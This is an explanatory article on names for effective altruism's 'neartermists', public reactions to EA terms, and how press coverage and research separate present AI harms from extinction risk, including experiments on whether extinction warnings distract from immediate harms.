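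Reinstein also wondered whether longtermists are a natural group. He pointed out that the strict version of longtermism, on which an action's long-run effects matter most, is a conclusion that people can reach or reject through many combinations of moral and factual beliefs. He imagined researchers who share values and data but produce different estimates of the benefits of nuclear energy. It would be strange to call those with high estimates "nuclear-ists" and treat them as a movement.

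### The alternatives

"Not longtermist" is the most accurate of the names, but it doesn't indicate what the people it describes are trying to do. Ryan Beck, who was new to EA, guessed that they would prefer a name for what they prioritise. "Not longtermist" is also as ambiguous as "longtermist" itself.

Open Philanthropy surveyed people inside and outside the organisation before it chose "global health and wellbeing". Berger recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that "evident impact" came about third. He liked its emphasis on feedback. For example, money for campaigns against cages had grown more than tenfold because funders could see that the early ones were working. But his team's goal was to improve health and wellbeing, and feedback was only a means to that. Reinstein thought "evident impact" was too narrow, since some people who are not longtermists want systemic changes whose effects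 are hard to measure.

"Global health and wellbeing" describes a goal, so it is a good name for a grant portfolio but an awkward one for people. Reinstein worried that it might leave out animals. He also thought it could be too broad, since longtermists want global wellbeing too. The philosopher Michael Plant liked it better than "neartermism", but in conversation he says that he focuses on "doing good now". That phrase is easy to understand and keeps the reference to time, though it doesn't fit deworming well if the main benefit is higher earnings decades later.

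EA Forum users later suggested more names in a separate thread, ranging from "EA Classic" to "non prophets". One user objected that another suggestion, "evidence-based effective altruists", implies longtermists have abandoned the movement's founding premise of weighing evidence. Another replied that "longtermist" is no fairer, since it implies that everyone else doesn't care about the future. One contributor had moved towards longtermism after losing faith in evidence-based methods such as randomised trials, whose results often fail to carry over to other places. The "evidence-based" name also leaves out people who make speculative bets on science or policy to help people alive today.

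Another contributor called himself "person-affecting" but admitted that the term does not cover all neartermists. It leaves out those who agree with longtermists about the value of future people but doubt that we can help them. It would include some people who work on AI risk for the sake of those already alive. People who haven't studied population ethics might also think it excludes animals.

The remaining option, Clare's, is to say only "global health", "animal welfare" or "catastrophic risk". These names work well for describing grants and jobs because they don't require guessing anyone's motives, but "not longtermist" is clearer for describing a disagreement about future people.

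### How the public reacts to related terms

In autumn 2024, Rethink Priorities tested how the public reacts to several EA terms. It didn't test "neartermism", "evident impact" or "global health and wellbeing", so the results can't show which name for neartermists people would like best, but they do show how people respond to names of this kind.

One study split about 2,100 American adults into three groups. The first saw only terms, the second only descriptions and the third both. "Longtermism" did poorly in all three, and people chose it most often as the item they liked least. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well throughout. Most terms did worse alone than with a description, largely because more people gave a neutral answer, perhaps not knowing what the terms meant.

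In a second study, about 1,200 British adults rated broad ideas and specific causes, all with descriptions. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction received the highest ratings. "Longtermism" came last by a wide margin, and the researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose "effective giving", the next lowest item, over it. Longtermism's average rating was still mildly positive, at 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. The comparison was somewhat uneven, at least in the American study, where the description of longtermism mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away" while the one for catastrophic risk listed concrete threats such as pandemics and nuclear war.

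People may have disliked "longtermism" because its benefits are remote, which would not count against "neartermism", or because they dislike any "-ism" about time, in which case "neartermism" would do badly too. Guesses about the reason deserve little trust, because when the researchers invited bets on six of their results on the prediction market Manifold, the odds favoured the wrong answer in four.

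Wording is also a problem when each cause is named separately. In a third study, about 1,400 American adults rated short descriptions of causes, each in a moderate or a more controversial version. People quite liked reducing suffering on factory farms and promoting alternatives, but the version about ending factory farming and campaigning against animal products was one of the least popular causes in the study.

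## Is neartermism the same as concern about the present harms of AI?

Neartermism differs from concern about the present harms of AI. A neartermist in EA is choosing between causes, such as malaria nets and preventing extinction, and may have no opinion about AI. The dispute that often appears in coverage of AI is about which dangers of that one technology deserve attention. One side worries about present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and fraud, and the other about catastrophes that more powerful systems might cause, including human extinction.

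### How the press draws the line

Journalists were describing the AI dispute in terms of time before ChatGPT came out. In August 2022, the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) described one group of researchers working on "AI ethics", especially privacy and bias, and another working on "alignment", the problem of getting more powerful systems to do what people want. Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce?* (2022) reprints Piper's account of what the first group thinks of the second.

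In July 2023 the Washington Post ran Nitasha Tiku's story about AI safety clubs at American universities, which the Anchorage Daily News also published as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). That September the security expert Bruce Schneier posted *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) on his blog. In autumn 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin published Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) and Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026).

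| Date | Writer or outlet | Words for the present side | Words for the future side |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Piper, Vox | "real problems we already experience today" | "future problems that might never come to be" |
| July 2023 | Tiku, in the Anchorage Daily News | "existing harms" | "a purely hypothetical risk" |
| September 2023 | Schneier on Security | "practical problems" arising "right now" | "far-future risks that sound like science fiction" |
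| September 2026 | Marcetic, Jacobin | "right now" | "sometime down the road" |
| November 2026 | Davis, Jacobin | "short-term" | "long-term" |

None of the five writers uses "neartermist" to separate present concerns from future ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the word has hardly spread beyond EA. Davis, the only one of the five who is sorting EA's own causes, comes closest with "short-term". He puts the Against Malaria Foundation on the short-term side, and AI safety, future pandemics and the suffering of wild animals on the long-term side. In the other four articles, the present concerns are things that AI does.

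A reader of Tiku's story could easily merge the two contrasts and conclude that the people fighting racist algorithms and the people buying mosquito nets are on the same side. Tiku reports the complaint that the AI safety movement has drawn attention away from harms such as racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage. Later she describes how global poverty slid down EA's list of causes, and how some longtermists put people millions of years from now ahead of "present-day suffering".

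By autumn 2026, officials in the Trump administration were attacking EA for spreading fear about AI, and much of the coverage treated the movement as mainly AI pessimists. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) mention that EA began with a pledge to give 10% of one's income to effective charities, but they focus on its link with fears of human extinction. A Talking Points Memo column from the same month, *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, goes further and groups EA with longtermism and the rationalist subculture under one abbreviation, "ERL". Abi Olvera, who has attended EA conferences since 2017, objected that most of EA looks nothing like these headlines. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), she pointed out that a movement known for funding bed nets had become known for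 saying that AI will kill us all. Readers who know only the later reputation have little reason to think that EA has neartermists.

### Different people and different budgets

The best-known critics who stress present harms are outside EA, and several are hostile to it. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that "the conversation is just hijacked". In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she called claims of existential risk overblown in a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*. She said the real problem was "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Émile Torres, a former member of the longtermist community, rejects EA as a whole, calling it "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026).

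The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is milder. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the group takes long-term risks seriously but works on "real, current, and immediate challenges". The paper finds weaknesses in both longtermism and effective altruism when people apply them to AI's social and political effects. The criticism of effective altruism would apply to EA's neartermists too, since they also compare causes by how much good each dollar does.

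In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. When he joined OpenAI for a year, Aaronson learned that the two communities "despise each other".

EA's global health donors mostly fund things unrelated to AI. Olvera says GiveWell's top charities provide bed nets, seasonal malaria medicine, vitamin A, and payments to families who vaccinate their babies. She puts the number of lives saved through GiveWell at about 340,000.

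Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of neartermist causes, also funds AI safety, but it mostly leaves the present harms of AI to others. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (Associated Press, 2025) puts its giving to date at more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health and more than $580 million to AI safety. Tuna said that bias and job disruption deserve attention, but that her organisation's comparative advantage lies in making increasingly capable AI systems safe and beneficial.

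Davis's figures for 2025 are quite different from the all-time totals, but they lead to the same conclusion. Using a public database of grants, he counted roughly $840 million from Coefficient Giving that year. Nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. The database probably misses some grants, because Coefficient Giving itself reported a little over $1 billion. The Associated Press's all-time figure for AI safety, about $580 million, was probably out of date or covered a narrower kind of work, since AI safety received most of $490 million in 2025 alone. Neither set of figures lists biased algorithms as a separate cause.

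A neartermist who wanted to fund work on biased algorithms would have to show that it does more good per dollar than bed nets, which would be difficult. Most critics aren't asking about cost-effectiveness. Gebru complains that technology leaders lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She demands accountability, and would have no reason to stop if she learned that bed nets do more good per dollar.

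EAs who consider moving away from AI safety don't usually turn to AI's present harms either. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a post for EA's organisers, some people want the movement to refocus on "classic" causes like global health and animal welfare. The post recommends adding neglected AI topics, including persuasion and the concentration of human power. These overlap with what the critics work on, but the post's stated aim is to prepare society for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.

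### Why people match them anyway

The two disputes share a vocabulary and some of their history. Miles Brundage divided AI issues into near-term and long-term ones in a 2017 guide to AI policy careers for 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky's post on "near-termist" worldviews appeared a few months later, in January 2018. Readers who saw both uses could reasonably assume that they referred to the same division.

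Another is that longtermist donors paid for much of the AI safety field. Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI, including a fellowship worth up to $80,000 a year for student leaders. Critics of AI safety and neartermists in EA can therefore both complain that longtermist money has gone to the wrong place. Both groups also tend to distrust speculation, which was one of Karnofsky's grounds for near-termism. (Some people in AI safety are not longtermists, since they expect a catastrophe within their own lifetimes.)

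Time and money are limited, so different kinds of work may compete, though not always with the rivals critics have in mind. Gabriel Mukobi, one of the students in Tiku's story, cared about animal welfare and wanted to end animal agriculture. He then joined Stanford's EA club and later founded an AI alignment group there. In his case, AI safety gained a worker from a neartermist cause, not from the campaign against biased algorithms.

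Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Tiku that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response, but that it and the larger dangers both come from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. If so, some technical research could help with both. This argument is less convincing for harms from systems that work as intended, such as surveillance.

### Four meanings of "near-term" AI research

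Even within AI research, "near-term" and "long-term" don't have a single meaning. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use the terms for four different things at once, and argued that each is a matter of degree. The racist mortgage software in Tiku's story makes a good test case:

| Dimension | The choice it describes | Where biased mortgage software falls |
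|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems or much more advanced ones | Current systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects or effects far in the future | Both: a family loses a home now, and its descendants may inherit less |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems or speculative ones | Unfair refusals are fairly well understood, effects on later generations less so |
| Extremity | Problems of any size or only the largest | Serious for each family and worse if many lenders use it, but far from extinction |

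The software counts as near-term if judged by its capabilities, but possibly as long-term if judged by its impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices caused by current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. They worry that researchers neglect such questions because neither camp sees them as its own. Most of their own work falls in this area, studying the medium- and long-term effects of current or slightly better systems.

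Only capabilities and impacts are about time. Prunkl and Whittlestone think certainty and extremity are better understood as motives for choosing a topic. They also mention moral motives that fit none of the four categories. For example, someone who believes the worst-off should come first will probably work on AI and social justice, whatever they think about speculative risks.

Mixing these dimensions leads people to argue about different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. The AI researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that point.

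EA's division between neartermists and longtermists doesn't match any of the four dimensions, because all four sort problems that involve AI. Malaria nets, for example, have no place on the capabilities scale. Certainty comes closest, since people who fund nets and people who fight biased software can both say they know the problem exists. The capabilities dimension also shifts over time, as systems that seemed remote in 2020 may be in daily use now.

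### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often say talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. In an article for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) names data centres and AI weapons among the things people overlook. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested this "distraction hypothesis".

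The experiments ran between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with another 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Everyone rated all three only in the third experiment.

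The warnings made people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. Whichever headlines they read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

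One result does fit the critics' hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses (69 across the three experiments), the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third, larger experiment found no such drop, only a small rise that could easily be due to chance. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, because the experiments found no consistent evidence of distraction but did not show that it never happens.

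The experiments also can't show what happens after months of alarming news, since participants read five headlines and answered in the same survey. The researchers recruited participants through the online panel Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and ideology, but that doesn't make the samples representative of either country. People who rate two dangers separately can also be very worried about both, while a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. The public mood has changed too. Forlini and Nolan cite a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

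A newer study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents to see which made people want to act. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The study didn't test for distraction, meaning whether hearing about one danger reduces concern about another. But it shows that people who fear catastrophe can also be interested in present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously, and they recommend talking about everyday harms because they think public pressure over jobs and children could also lead to rules against the largest risks.

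### Funding and policy attention

Critics can accept the results of Hoes and Gilardi and still think extinction warnings do damage, because public concern doesn't decide where grants go or what regulators work on. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

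Gebru's charge of regulatory capture is of this kind. A voter may worry about biased lending as much as ever while officials spend their time on rules for systems that don't exist yet. To test the charge, researchers would need to examine budgets, hearings and laws, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

Judging by Tuna's remarks and the movement's habits, if Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety tomorrow, the money would more likely go to pandemic preparedness, malaria or farm animals than to campaigns against biased algorithms. The critics have a better case about political attention, since AI bills compete for the same legislators. But industry opposition may be a bigger problem for the critics than this competition. CSET's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside* summarises an op-ed in which Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold warn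 that while "doomers" and "ethicists" attack each other, technology companies and investors are preparing to oppose practical AI controls of either kind.
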